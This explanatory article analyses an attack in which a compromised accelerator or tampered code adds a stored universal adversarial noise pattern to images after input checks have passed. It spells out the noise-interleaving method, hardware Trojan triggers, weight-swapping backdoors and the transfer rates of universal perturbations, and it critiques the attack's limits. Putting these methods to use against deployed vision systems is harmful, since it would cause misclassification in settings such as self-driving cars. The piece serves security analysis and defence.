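# Adversarial noise injected inside AI accelerators: why input checks miss it and what hardware verification can do

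## What are AI accelerators, adversarial noise and hardware Trojans?

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that runs the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than an ordinary processor. Adversarial noise is a small, deliberately computed change to an input, such as a photograph, that makes a neural network answer wrongly. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) combines the three in an attack where a compromised accelerator adds the noise after the image has passed inspection. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has a working camera and an authentic model for recognising road signs, but the device that runs the model stores a noise pattern and adds it to every image the camera captures.

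### From camera to decision

Tesla's first self-driving chip, which the company put into cars in 2019, is one example. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, a reference page on the design, the cameras feed the chip through a serial interface, and an image signal processor reduces noise and brings out detail in bright and dark areas. The frame then goes into memory. Twelve general-purpose processor cores serve as the host, the ordinary processor that prepares inputs and sends them to the accelerator. To start a run, software on the host gives the accelerator the memory addresses of the new frame, the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the place to store the result. The accelerator then runs the entire network on its own. A stop instruction at the end triggers an interrupt, and the host picks up the result.

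Inside the accelerator, the data pass through 32 MiB of fast on-chip memory. On every clock cycle, 256 bytes of image or intermediate data and 128 bytes of weights move from this memory into a grid of 96 by 96 multiply-accumulate units, or MACs. A MAC multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Image networks consist almost entirely of these operations. They made up 99.7% of the operations in the example network that Tesla's engineers Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues showed in a 2019 talk. The second generation of the chip, in cars since February 2023, has three grids of the same size instead of two, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*.

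The last layer of a classifier produces logits, one score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the answer. Some systems leave that choice to the host, while others make it on the chip. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes an on-chip example built with FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into a design for a reconfigurable chip. A block called Label Select picks the class directly after the last layer. In the Tesla, two chips each use the network's results to form a driving plan from the same sensor data, and a safety processor lets the car act only if the plans agree. This guards against the failure of one chip, but it helps much less if both chips carry the same malicious design and make the same mistake.

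Input checks usually run early on this path. The defences that Sadi and colleagues set out to bypass use an extra neural network to look for noise at the image source, before the accelerator fetches the frame. The frame then passes through more hardware. NVIDIA's *Unit Description* for NVDLA, a complete accelerator design that the company has published, lists five stages for a convolution: a unit that fetches data from external memory, an on-chip buffer, a sequencer that feeds data out of the buffer, the MACs, and an accumulator for the sums. If a clean frame changes in any of the first three stages, the MACs process the changed version.

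How much of this the host can observe depends on the design. NVIDIA's *Hardware Architectural Specification* describes an independent mode, in which each block reads its data from memory and writes its output back, and a fused mode, in which blocks save time by passing data directly to each other through small queues. NVIDIA's *NVDLA Primer* recommends that the accelerator share its main memory interface with the host's processor. The host could therefore, in principle, read each layer's output in independent mode, but fewer intermediate results reach memory in fused mode. With a chip like Tesla's, which runs the whole network unattended, the host normally handles only the input image and the final result.

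### Convolution and the first layer

Image networks consist largely of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. If the filter moves one pixel at a time and the image has no padding at its edges, the formula that NVIDIA gives comes down to

y(w, h, k) = Σ x(w + r, h + s, c) · wt(r, s, c, k), summed over all r, s and c.

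Here x is the input, and c runs over its channels, which are red, green and blue in a photograph. The indices r and s run over the positions inside the filter, wt holds the weights, k is the number of the filter, and y is the output at position (w, h). A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image takes 27 multiply-accumulates for each output number. One network run by Ahmed and colleagues, a small one for images of 32 by 32 pixels, has 64 such filters in its first layer, each with 30 by 30 output positions. That layer takes about 1.56 million multiply-accumulates per image.

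Only the first layer takes pixels as input. Every later layer takes numbers computed by the layer before it, which no longer form an ordinary picture. The accelerator design that NVIDIA published therefore has a special image-input mode for the first layer, which fetches data along a different path because pixels come in a different format. An attacker whose noise was made for pictures has to add it no later than the first layer's input.

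Convolution has another convenient property. Put x + v in place of x, and the sum splits in two:

Σ (x + v) · wt = Σ x · wt + Σ v · wt

Adding noise v to the picture therefore has the same effect as adding the convolution of v to the first layer's sums, so malicious logic never has to assemble a noisy picture. Noise interleaving, which places rows of stored noise between the image rows, relies on this.

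### Noise for one image and noise for all images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very simple way to compute adversarial noise, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Training tries to minimise the cost J, which is high when the network, with weights θ, gives a wrong answer for an input x whose correct answer is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the cost. The method ignores the gradient's size and moves every pixel by the same small step ε in the direction that increases the cost. These changes make up the noise η, and the attacked image is x + η.

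Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. MACs compute weighted sums of the form w · x over n inputs, and changing the input by η changes the sum by w · η. If η moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, every product increases and the sum grows by εmn. In one of their examples, on a photograph, ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. With that ε, 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01 (figures chosen only for illustration), the sum grows by 10.5. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel out on average. A single first-layer sum in a convolutional network has only a few dozen terms, so the effect has to build up over many layers, all of which the gradient takes into account.

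Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that deep networks behave linearly enough for this argument to hold. Their main evidence was that such a crude method worked. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it made one type of network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits with that much noise on them.

The fast gradient sign method needs a fresh computation for every image, and it needs the network's gradient. A small circuit hidden in an accelerator is badly placed to supply either, but it can store a constant. This is why universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) matter here. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v such that, for a classifier f,

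f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most images x.

Formally, the size of v must stay within a limit, ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and v must change the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least 1 − δ. In one of their settings, no pixel value could change by more than 10, on images whose largest values averaged about 250. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images. Whenever v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds to v the smallest change that does, then trims v if it exceeds the limit.

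The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes, and under that limit it was between 78% and 94% on the six networks they tried. Any change counts, so an image that the network mislabeled from the start counts as fooled even if the noise changes its label to the correct one.

A noise pattern computed on one network also fools others to some extent, so Sadi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only what kind of task the model performs, such as image classification.

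### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan usually has two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, and the payload is what it does once active. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example with three signals in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*. T1 and T2 form the trigger, and P is a signal that the rest of the chip uses. P is inverted when T1 and T2 are both 1 and otherwise passes through unchanged. This requires only two gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only when T1 and T2 are both 1, and an XOR gate inverts P whenever the AND gate outputs 1.

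P′ = P XOR (T1 AND T2)

If two trigger signals are each 1 in one clock cycle out of a thousand, independently of each other, both are 1 about once in a million cycles. Real triggers can depend on many more signals. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, write that a trigger often fires in only 1 of 2⁶⁴ states. A tester who tried a billion states per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Their example combines an AND-gate trigger with a multiplexer, a switch that selects one of several inputs. When the trigger fires, the multiplexer sends secret data to an output pin.

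Triggers can also depend on past events. A combinational trigger fires when certain signals occur at the same moment, while a sequential one fires after a series of events, which it tracks with a counter or other memory. The Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues ran on a reconfigurable chip counts inputs. One version acts on every fifth image, and the other on every image from the fifth onward. FINN's own verification simulates a single input and resets the circuit each time, so it missed the Trojan despite this low count. A few published Trojans have no trigger and are always on. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of the field by Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), calls these rare, since ordinary tests would probably reveal their effect.

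### Malware, faults and backdoors

*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, classes ordinary adversarial attacks as "evasion". These attacks add noise to the input data, where a check could detect it. Four other kinds of attack can leave the input clean and still produce a wrong answer.

| Attack | Where the change sits | How it gets there | What removes it |
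|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Software on the host | Someone installs it on a working system | Usually a clean reinstallation |
| Induced fault | Data in memory, or a passing error in a circuit | Interference from outside while the system runs | Reloading the data |
| Model backdoor | The model's weights | Usually tampering with training | Retraining or replacing the model |
| Hardware Trojan | The circuit | Tampering during design or manufacture | Replacing the chip, or loading a clean design onto a reconfigurable one |

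Real attacks do not always fit in one row. Sadi and colleagues describe an attack in which malware alters the inputs to the software function that runs the convolution. This requires control over low-level code that runs after the input check, but no malicious gate.

Rowhammer is the best-known fault induced from outside. A program repeatedly accesses the same rows of a memory chip until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. This corrupts the data but leaves the circuit as designed. Estimates of how practical this is vary widely. Lee and colleagues cite work that flipped about 20 chosen bits in 100 seconds or less, while Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, call the method unreliable and cite a finding that one flip could take days. Encrypting and authenticating everything in external memory exposes flipped bits, but it doesn't stop a Trojan inside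 the accelerator, which can act after the chip has decrypted and verified the data.

A model backdoor makes a network misbehave whenever a chosen pattern appears in its input. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data. Running the same model on a second, trusted chip would distinguish a backdoor from a Trojan, provided the trigger activates during the comparison, because a backdoor is in the model's weights and would also cause misbehavior on the second chip. Warnecke and colleagues combined the two in a Trojan that replaces 30 of a model's parameters inside the accelerator, so that the chip runs a backdoored model while the stored model file remains unaltered.

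### The assumption under attack

Many parties handle a chip before it reaches a user. A designer combines original circuits with ready-made blocks from outside suppliers, a vendor's software tools turn the design into gates, a foundry manufactures the chip, and an integrator builds it into a product. Any of these parties may have a motive to insert a Trojan, as Clements and Lao noted in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), one of the first papers to propose hardware Trojans that target neural networks.

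Most work on machine learning security has assumed that if the input and the model are genuine, the computation is too. Warnecke and colleagues call this the key assumption behind existing defences. According to Ahmed and colleagues, compilers such as FINN rely on a similar assumption, that the generated hardware computes the same thing as the software model. Tesla's chip runs only code that Tesla has cryptographically signed, according to WikiChip, but a signature on code is not evidence that the circuit running it is genuine.

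Let f be the model, x the input image, and g the function the chip actually computes. Inspecting the image checks x, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file checks f, but neither shows whether g equals f. In the noise attack, g(x) = f(x) while the trigger is off, as it is during nearly all testing, and g(x) = f(x + v) once it is on, where v is the adversarial noise. Both checks miss v because the chip adds it after both have been done.

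## How can an accelerator add noise to an input that has already been checked?

Sadi and colleagues posted their attack as a preprint in 2021 and published a journal version in September 2023. In their method, tampered code places the noise beside the picture in memory after the input check, without adding it to the picture itself. The multiplications in the network's first layer then combine the two.

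### What the attacker knows and controls

The paper assumes that conventional security measures protect the camera and the circuits that digitise its pictures, so every image arrives clean. It also assumes that the model is genuine and has no backdoor. The attacker knows only the model's task, but can plant malware or a Trojan in the machine and has one universal noise pattern computed in advance.

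The noise pattern can be stored in read-only memory on the chip or in other non-volatile memory, or it can arrive with malware. It stays unused until something activates the attack. Sadi and colleagues mention malware, software-controlled Trojans and unused instructions in the processor's instruction set as possible triggers, but they don't describe a trigger in detail.

Normally the host writes the rows of an image one after another into main memory, and the accelerator copies them into its own buffer. Under attack, a row of noise follows each row of the image in memory, and the accelerator fetches both after a check at the image source has finished.

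The altered data briefly exist outside the accelerator. In the attack the paper demonstrates, tampered code arranges the rows, and the accelerator does correct arithmetic on whatever it fetches, so calling this an accelerator-level attack slightly overstates the accelerator's role. The noise and the image do first combine inside the accelerator. Malicious logic in its fetching unit could in principle arrange the rows without the host's help, but the paper contains no design for such logic.

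### Adding noise without an addition

The method relies on the property of convolution described earlier. With F for the filter, x for the image, v for the noise and * for convolution,

F * (x + v) = F * x + F * v.

An ordinary attack computes the left side by adding the noise to the image first. Noise interleaving computes the right side by applying the filter to image rows and noise rows separately and adding the two sums in the accumulator. For the result to be correct, each row of the filter has to appear twice, once for an image row and once for the noise row after it. The filter also has to move down two rows at a time instead of one, which doubles the vertical stride but leaves the horizontal stride unchanged.

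We can check this by hand with a picture one pixel wide. Its rows are 5, 7 and 6, the noise rows are 1, −1 and 1, and the filter is (2, 3). Adding the noise to the picture gives rows 6, 6 and 7. Interleaving the picture and noise rows gives 5, 1, 7, −1, 6, 1, and repeating each filter row gives (2, 2, 3, 3).

| Output | Filter on the noisy picture | Longer filter on the interleaved rows |
|---|---|---|
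| First | 2·6 + 3·6 = 30 | 2·5 + 2·1 + 3·7 + 3·(−1) = 30 |
| Second | 2·6 + 3·7 = 33 | 2·7 + 2·(−1) + 3·6 + 3·1 = 33 |

The clean picture would have given 31 and 32. Doubling the longer filter's stride from one row to two makes it skip the position that covers 1, 7, −1 and 6, where it would pair each noise row with the wrong image row and produce an output that belongs to neither picture.

The general proof is just as short. Call the interleaved data z, with z(2h) = x(h) and z(2h + 1) = v(h), and call the longer filter u, with u(2s) = u(2s + 1) = wt(s). When the filter starts at row 2h, its output is

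Σ z(2h + t) · u(t) = Σ [z(2h + 2s) + z(2h + 2s + 1)] · wt(s) = Σ [x(h + s) + v(h + s)] · wt(s).

The first sum runs over the rows t of the longer filter, and the other two run over the rows s of the original one. The last expression is the convolution of the noisy picture. Channels and horizontal positions add more terms of the same kind. The attacker does not need to know the weights, because the victim's own filters process the noise. Only the first layer changes, and every later layer runs as usual.

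The equality is exact, but an accelerator needs separate vertical and horizontal stride settings to run the method as described. Interleaving requires a vertical stride twice the horizontal one, whereas the usual textbook formula, as in the survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), has a single stride for both directions. The noise, unlike raw pixels, also contains negative numbers, so both have to be in a signed format. The result differs slightly from using an ordinary noisy image file, because pixel values in a file are capped at maximum brightness and the interleaved sums are not.

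### Storage and extra arithmetic

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a noise pattern of that size takes 75,264 bytes, or about 74 KB, at 4 bits per value. Sadi and colleagues consider 4 bits enough because the noise is at most 5% as strong as the image, which is about 12 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, and there are 25 whole numbers from −12 to 12. Unless the attacker rounds the noise more coarsely, each value needs a fifth bit for the sign, and the pattern grows to about 92 KB, though compression might offset some of the increase.

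A 74 KB pattern would take up about a quarter of one percent of the on-chip memory in a large accelerator such as Tesla's. It would be hard to overlook in a typical embedded processor, which has a few hundred kilobytes of on-chip storage according to the 2017 survey. Larger images also need larger patterns. An input of 1,280 by 960 pixels (a size chosen for illustration) would need 1.8 MB.

Other Trojans need far less hardware. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes one for an open-source chip design that runs language models. It overwrites a few values inside the network and stores no pattern, so it doesn't need the roughly 600,000 bits that a 74 KB pattern takes up. On a reconfigurable chip, it added four lookup tables, which are the chip's basic logic elements, and six flip-flops, which hold one bit each. It raised estimated power by 0.07%.

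The extra arithmetic is easy to work out from the layer sizes. Repeating every filter row doubles the multiply-accumulates in the first layer, so the added work equals that layer's normal share of the total. VGG-16, a network from Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours at 224 by 224 positions:

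224 · 224 · 64 · (3 · 3 · 3) = 86.7 million.

ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), uses larger filters at fewer positions. AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, uses even larger filters. The figures below use the network totals from *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*.

| Network | First layer | First-layer MACs | MACs in the whole network | Added work |
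|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 64 filters, 3 × 3, at 224 × 224 positions | 86.7 million | 15.5 billion | 0.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 64 filters, 7 × 7, at 112 × 112 positions | 118.0 million | 3.9 billion | 3.0% |
| AlexNet | 96 filters, 11 × 11, at 55 × 55 positions | 105.4 million | 724 million | 14.6% |

For VGG-16 the cost is trivial. For AlexNet it is not.

Sadi and colleagues chose interleaving because adding the noise on the host would take 150,528 additions, which they think might raise an alarm. I don't find this convincing, because interleaving replaces those additions with 86.7 million multiply-accumulates on VGG-16, 576 times as many operations, and something still has to copy the 150,528 noise values into place.

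An ordinary processor does either job in well under a millisecond. Interleaving makes more sense for malicious hardware, which could redirect memory reads without adders of its own.

The number of operations the attack adds is a poor guide to how much time it adds. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Sadi and colleagues cite as an example of an accelerator with MACs to spare, has 65,536 of them. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the TPU runs at 700 MHz and multiplies up to 256 inputs by a 256-by-256 block of weights in each clock cycle. If it takes in a whole filter window at once, the attack raises VGG-16's inputs per window from 27 to 54, which still fit, so it adds no multiplication time. If it handles each position in the filter separately, the first layer needs 18 passes over the image instead of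 9. The extra passes take about 0.65 milliseconds, which is longer than the 0.34 milliseconds the entire network would take with every MAC busy. The attack could therefore be invisible on one accelerator and obvious on another. Sadi and colleagues used a simulator that tracks every clock cycle, but they report no cycle counts.

### Does zero-skipping hide the extra work?

Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to a sum, so some accelerators skip it. Sadi and colleagues argue that this skipping hides their attack. Digitised images and filters contain zeros, and the number of zeros varies between images, so the number of multiplications does too. A monitor would have no fixed count to compare with, and the attack's extra work would form no constant pattern across images.

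*FeatureBleed* (2026) reports that running time on AMX, the accelerator built into recent Intel Xeon processors, depended on how many operands were zero. The TPU, however, does not skip zeros. Jouppi and colleagues write that its designers left out this feature to save development time, and they present the chip's predictable timing as an advantage. Other designs only switch off the multiplier when an operand is zero, which saves energy but leaves the number of clock cycles unchanged.

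Even in accelerators that skip zeros, the first layer's input usually has few to skip. Most zeros in a network's data come from ReLU, an operation between layers that replaces negative values with zero, and the input pixels haven't been through it. In *SCNN*, Parashar, Rhu and colleagues (2017) measured three image networks and found that early layers typically had fewer zeros than later ones. *Leaky Nets* (2021) offers indirect support, because its timing attack on zero-skipping networks could reconstruct handwritten digits, which are mostly blank background, but did not work on general images. Zeros in the filters don't help the attacker much either, because they stay in the same places for every image and so cause no variation on their own.

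Across a whole network, the normal variation in work between images can still be larger than the work the attack adds. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020) found that the share of zeros varied by nearly 6% across 500 small photographs in one network, so a monitor that checked one image at a time could miss an extra 0.6% or 3%. Averaging over many images would reveal the increase, provided the monitor had a trustworthy baseline from similar images. For illustration, suppose the total work varies with a standard deviation of 1.5%. Over 100 images, the uncertainty in the average falls to 0.15%, and a constant increase of 0.6% is four times as large. Counting the first layer's operations separately would make the attack easier to detect, since it roughly doubles them.

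Zero-skipping may therefore hide the attack from a crude check on total running time. The paper includes no measurements showing that it hides the attack from any other check.

### What happened to the labels

For the experiment, Sadi and colleagues made a universal noise pattern with software that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had released. They limited its strength to 5% of the images' maximum and added the same pattern to all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran the resulting images through four pretrained networks.

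| Network | Share of labels that changed |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% |
| VGG-16 | 88.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 85.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% |

They also tried two kinds of random noise. Random noise as weak as the adversarial pattern reduced accuracy only slightly, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance of this size would have confused the networks. To do damage similar to the adversarial pattern's, random noise had to be about as strong as the image itself. Noise that strong needs 8 bits per value instead of 4 and would be plainly visible to anyone who saw the resulting picture, so an attacker has reason to compute an adversarial pattern instead.

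The percentages are fooling rates, so a switch from one terrier to another counts as much as a switch from a dog to a lorry, and ImageNet has 120 classes for dog breeds alone. The attacker can't choose the new label. Sadi and colleagues don't report which network they used to compute the pattern, so it is unclear how many of the four results show that the noise also works on other networks. All four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and none classifies road signs, the task in the paper's opening example.

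The team got these results in ordinary software, by adding the noise directly to the images and running the networks in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. A separate hardware simulation showed that interleaving can be carried out on a system with an accelerator. The algebra connects the two. If interleaving gives the first layer the same sums as a noisy picture, the later layers should give the same labels.

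### What the simulation contained

The simulated system used OpenRISC, a small open-source processor, as its host and a grid of MACs as its accelerator. The team described the accelerator and the memory holding the noise in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which software converts into logic gates. The convolution routine was an ordinary C program.

To carry out the attack, a script with root access, the highest level of control over a computer, altered that program's compiled code before it ran. The altered routine interleaved the rows, repeated the filter rows and doubled the stride. How malware would get root access was outside the paper's scope, but Sadi and colleagues cite earlier attacks as evidence that it can.

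The team did not build a Trojan circuit or manufacture a chip for this experiment, so the paper gives no area or power figures for the malicious logic and no trigger that a tester could try to find. The journal version lists an implementation in real accelerator hardware as future work. The team also did not run any detector against the attack. They argue that it gets past existing detectors because of where those detectors sit and what kinds of noise they were designed for.

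A short change to one routine is enough to feed noise into a network whose input and weights are both genuine. But the evidence for this comes from tampered software that uses an accelerator, and the claim that a malicious accelerator could do the same still rests on argument.

### Why not just change the answer?

An attacker with root access has easier options, such as making the code that rearranges the rows overwrite the final label instead. That would require no stored pattern or extra multiplications, and the attacker could choose which wrong answer to give. A hardware Trojan can also alter the output. The one that Ahmed and colleagues placed in a reconfigurable chip changes the logits just before the chip picks a class.

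Injected noise leaves the intermediate results consistent with the final scores, because every layer after the first computes correctly from the data it receives. If an engineer saved the output of a middle layer and recomputed the rest on a trusted machine, the label would match. That check would catch an overwritten label, but catching the noise requires recomputing the first layer from the clean image.

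Noise would also suit an attacker who controls only the early part of the path, such as the supplier of the block that fetches data from memory, and who may have no access to the output. This is the most plausible case for the attack, but the paper's experiment doesn't cover it, since the script could change anything on the machine. I think the objection succeeds against the attack that Sadi and colleagues ran.

 

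### Would anyone notice?

If the noise were always on, any customer who ran a handful of familiar images through the chip would notice that something was wrong. The noise leaves 15.8% of ResNet-50's labels unchanged. If it affects each image independently, the chance that five test images all keep their usual labels is 0.158⁵, or about 1 in 10,000.

The attack therefore needs a trigger. Noise that was active for one image in a thousand would change fewer than 0.1% of ResNet-50's labels, too few to stand out in an overall accuracy figure. The harm would then depend on whether the attacker could choose the right moment, such as the few seconds when a self-driving car is crossing a junction. Sadi and colleagues leave the trigger to malware or a Trojan that they don't specify, so their fooling rates measure the attack's effect once it is on, not how reliably an attacker could turn it on.

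### Do enclaves help?

Intel's SGX is a processor feature that sets aside a protected region of memory, called an enclave, which even the operating system can't read or change. Sadi and colleagues argue that SGX doesn't stop their attack, because the attacker knows the noise pattern and the malicious convolution routine in advance. The attacker can add both to the program before it enters the enclave, so nothing inside needs to change afterwards.

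This leaves out remote attestation, an important part of SGX. While an enclave loads, the processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its initial code and data. The processor can then send a signed report of that fingerprint to someone elsewhere, who compares it with the fingerprint of the program they expected. An attacker with root access can load an altered program, but its fingerprint will be different. The model's owner can also keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to an enclave with the right fingerprint.

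Whether attestation catches the tampering therefore depends on when it happens. In the paper's experiment, the script changed the code after compilation and before it ran. Attestation would have exposed this change if the developer had recorded the compiled program's fingerprint and someone had checked it. If the attacker had altered the source code or the compiler's output before the developer recorded the fingerprint, the malicious routine would have been part of the expected program and would have passed. Attestation would also miss noise that arrives later as data, because the fingerprint covers only what the enclave contains at the start.

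A better reason to doubt that SGX would stop noise injection applies to the hardware version of the attack. An enclave protects code and data on the host's processor, but a separate accelerator lies outside it, so the program in the enclave has to send the image out to use the accelerator. Malicious logic can then add noise without changing the enclave's fingerprint, and the program gets back a wrong label for a clean image.

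## How well does one fixed noise pattern work on current models?

Once the trigger fires, the damage depends on the stored pattern. The best patterns published in 2025 change more than 90% of an image classifier's answers if the attacker had a copy of the model when computing them. On a model the attacker has never seen, the success rate ranges from about 20% to more than 90%, and is highest when that model closely resembles the one the attacker used.

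### Computing the pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on a sample of images until the fooling rate on that sample reached a chosen target. Their main sample had 10,000 photographs, ten for each ImageNet class. A pattern computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of more than 30% of new images. Shuffling the sample produced a different pattern that also worked, so a defender who searches a chip's memory for one known pattern could miss many others.

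Later methods resemble ordinary training, except that the network's weights w stay fixed and the pattern v changes. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, looked for the v that maximises the average error over N images:

(1/N) Σ l(w, xᵢ + v), with ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

Here l is the network's error on one image and ε is the noise limit. Each step takes a small batch of images, moves v in the direction that raises their average error, and trims v to stay within ε. Capping each image's error keeps any one image from dominating the average. On two networks, this method was about 13 times faster than the older algorithm.

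*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the training task harder. Before each update to the pattern v, the method slightly adjusts both the network's weights and the images so that the network becomes more confident in its original answers. With 500 images, the pattern for GoogLeNet changed 88% of the network's labels.

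Making the pattern takes little computing, but getting it into the victim's hardware is far harder. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed 900 images and about 13 minutes on one desktop graphics card to make theirs.

### Why one pattern can work on most images

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into labeled regions separated by decision boundaries. The smallest change that takes an image to a boundary meets that boundary at a right angle. If the directions of these changes had nothing in common from one image to the next, the best universal pattern would have to be about as large as random noise with the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 for most ImageNet photographs, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared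 pixel changes. Their universal patterns had a length of 2,000.

They then checked how much the directions overlap. They computed r(x) for many images, scaled each vector to the same length and used the vectors as the columns of a matrix. Its singular values show how many independent directions are needed to describe the columns. These values fell off quickly, so a small set of directions accounts for most of the boundary crossings, although an image has about 150,000 values that could vary.

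A random direction drawn from the 100 strongest, scaled to a length of 2,000, changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images. A completely random direction of the same length changed 10%, and the optimised pattern changed 85%. The effect therefore comes partly from shared directions and partly from searching for the best one among them.

### Known and unknown models

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each pattern on the five networks they had not used to make it. Fooling rates were 39% to 74%, compared with 78% to 94% on the original networks. Sadi and colleagues reported 84% to 91% with slightly stronger noise. Even allowing for that difference, their result looks more like one for a known model, and an attacker who knows only the task would probably do worse.

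More recent tests show a similar gap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested their attack on five convolutional classifiers. Wang and colleagues attacked seven vision transformers that read microscope images of tissue. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and then relates the patches to each other. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) covers attacks on models that match pictures with text, including several versions of OpenAI's CLIP. An attack on these models succeeds if the model no longer ranks the correct caption first.

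| Model under attack | Noise limit, out of 255 | Did the attacker have the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional classifiers | 10 | Yes | 92.9% to 98.4% of labels changed |
| The same five | 10 | No, only another of the five | 38.9% to 95.5% of labels changed |
| The same five | 10 | No, only a vision transformer | 39.5% to 54.6% of labels changed, averaged over the five |
| UNI2-h (tissue images) | 20 | Yes | Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.3% |
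| Virchow2 (tissue images) | 20 | No, only UNI2-h | Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath (tissue images) | 20 | No, only UNI2-h | Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 48.7% |
| CLIP with 16-pixel patches | 12 | Yes | 80.5% success |
| Six other picture-and-text models | 12 | No, only that CLIP | 20.3% to 67.4% success |

The 95.5% comes from VGG-16 and VGG-19, two versions of almost the same design. Without that pair, the highest rate on an unknown classifier is 81.5%. An attacker who doesn't know the target model can also compute one pattern on several models at once. A pattern made on AlexNet and VGG-16 together changed 66% of GoogLeNet's labels, while patterns made on each network alone changed 54% and 57%. Wang and colleagues found that using more models made the pattern's effect more even across unknown models but weaker on each model used to compute it.

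An accuracy of 12.3% is about what guessing among nine tissue types would give. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. But the noise limit of 20 is twice the usual one, and the same pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20% on tissue images from a different collection.

Patterns for transformers seem to depend on the patch grid. The ones Wang and colleagues computed often show a grid that lines up with the patches. The CLIP pattern succeeded 28% of the time on a version with 32-pixel patches and 37% on a larger version with 14-pixel patches, but about 66% on two versions built from convolutional networks. Mismatched grids might explain the gap, though Zhang, Bai and Huang don't test this. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites work reporting that patterns designed for convolutional networks also have limitations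 on transformers.

The CLIP figures in the table are for image noise alone. The full attack also replaces a word in the text, which noise in the image path cannot do. The effect was milder when both the model and the task were new. A pattern computed on CLIP lowered another model's caption score, which compares its captions with human ones, from 131.4 to 106.6. That model was BLIP. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) addresses this weaker effect with patterns meant to carry over between data sets, models and tasks. Against models that answer questions about several images at once, the pattern in *LAMP* (2026) still succeeded about 70% of the time with either of two defences in place.

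### Object detectors

A self-driving car needs the position of several objects at once, so there is no single label to change. In *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), Wu, Chan and colleagues attacked two detectors, YOLOv3 (2018) and YOLOv4 (2020), in a driving simulator. They had access to both models and used a noise limit of 8. Their noise raises the detector's confidence and shrinks its boxes, which fills the frame with small objects that aren't there. Tracking software then tries to follow these from frame to frame.

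Wu and colleagues first updated the noise on every frame. An overall tracking score fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLOv3 and to 25–27% with YOLOv4. In the worst case, there were almost nine errors for every real object. A chip with one stored pattern can't adapt its noise to each frame. They also computed a fixed pattern on one simulated map and applied it to all seven. The fixed pattern was generally less effective but still made tracking worse with both detectors.

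Most of the false objects YOLOv3 detected were birds, and most of those YOLOv4 detected were chairs. Driving systems mainly track vehicles and often filter out detections like these, so the practical harm could be much smaller than you would expect from the tracking scores. Wu and colleagues expect that a pattern aimed at particular objects would do more harm.

### Wrong answers and chosen answers

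An untargeted pattern only has to change the model's answer, but the new answers are far from random. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one label to another whenever most images of the first class were given the second label. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most of them pointed to the same label, which the team called a dominant label. No step in the algorithm favors these labels, and the team guessed that they occupy large regions of the image space.

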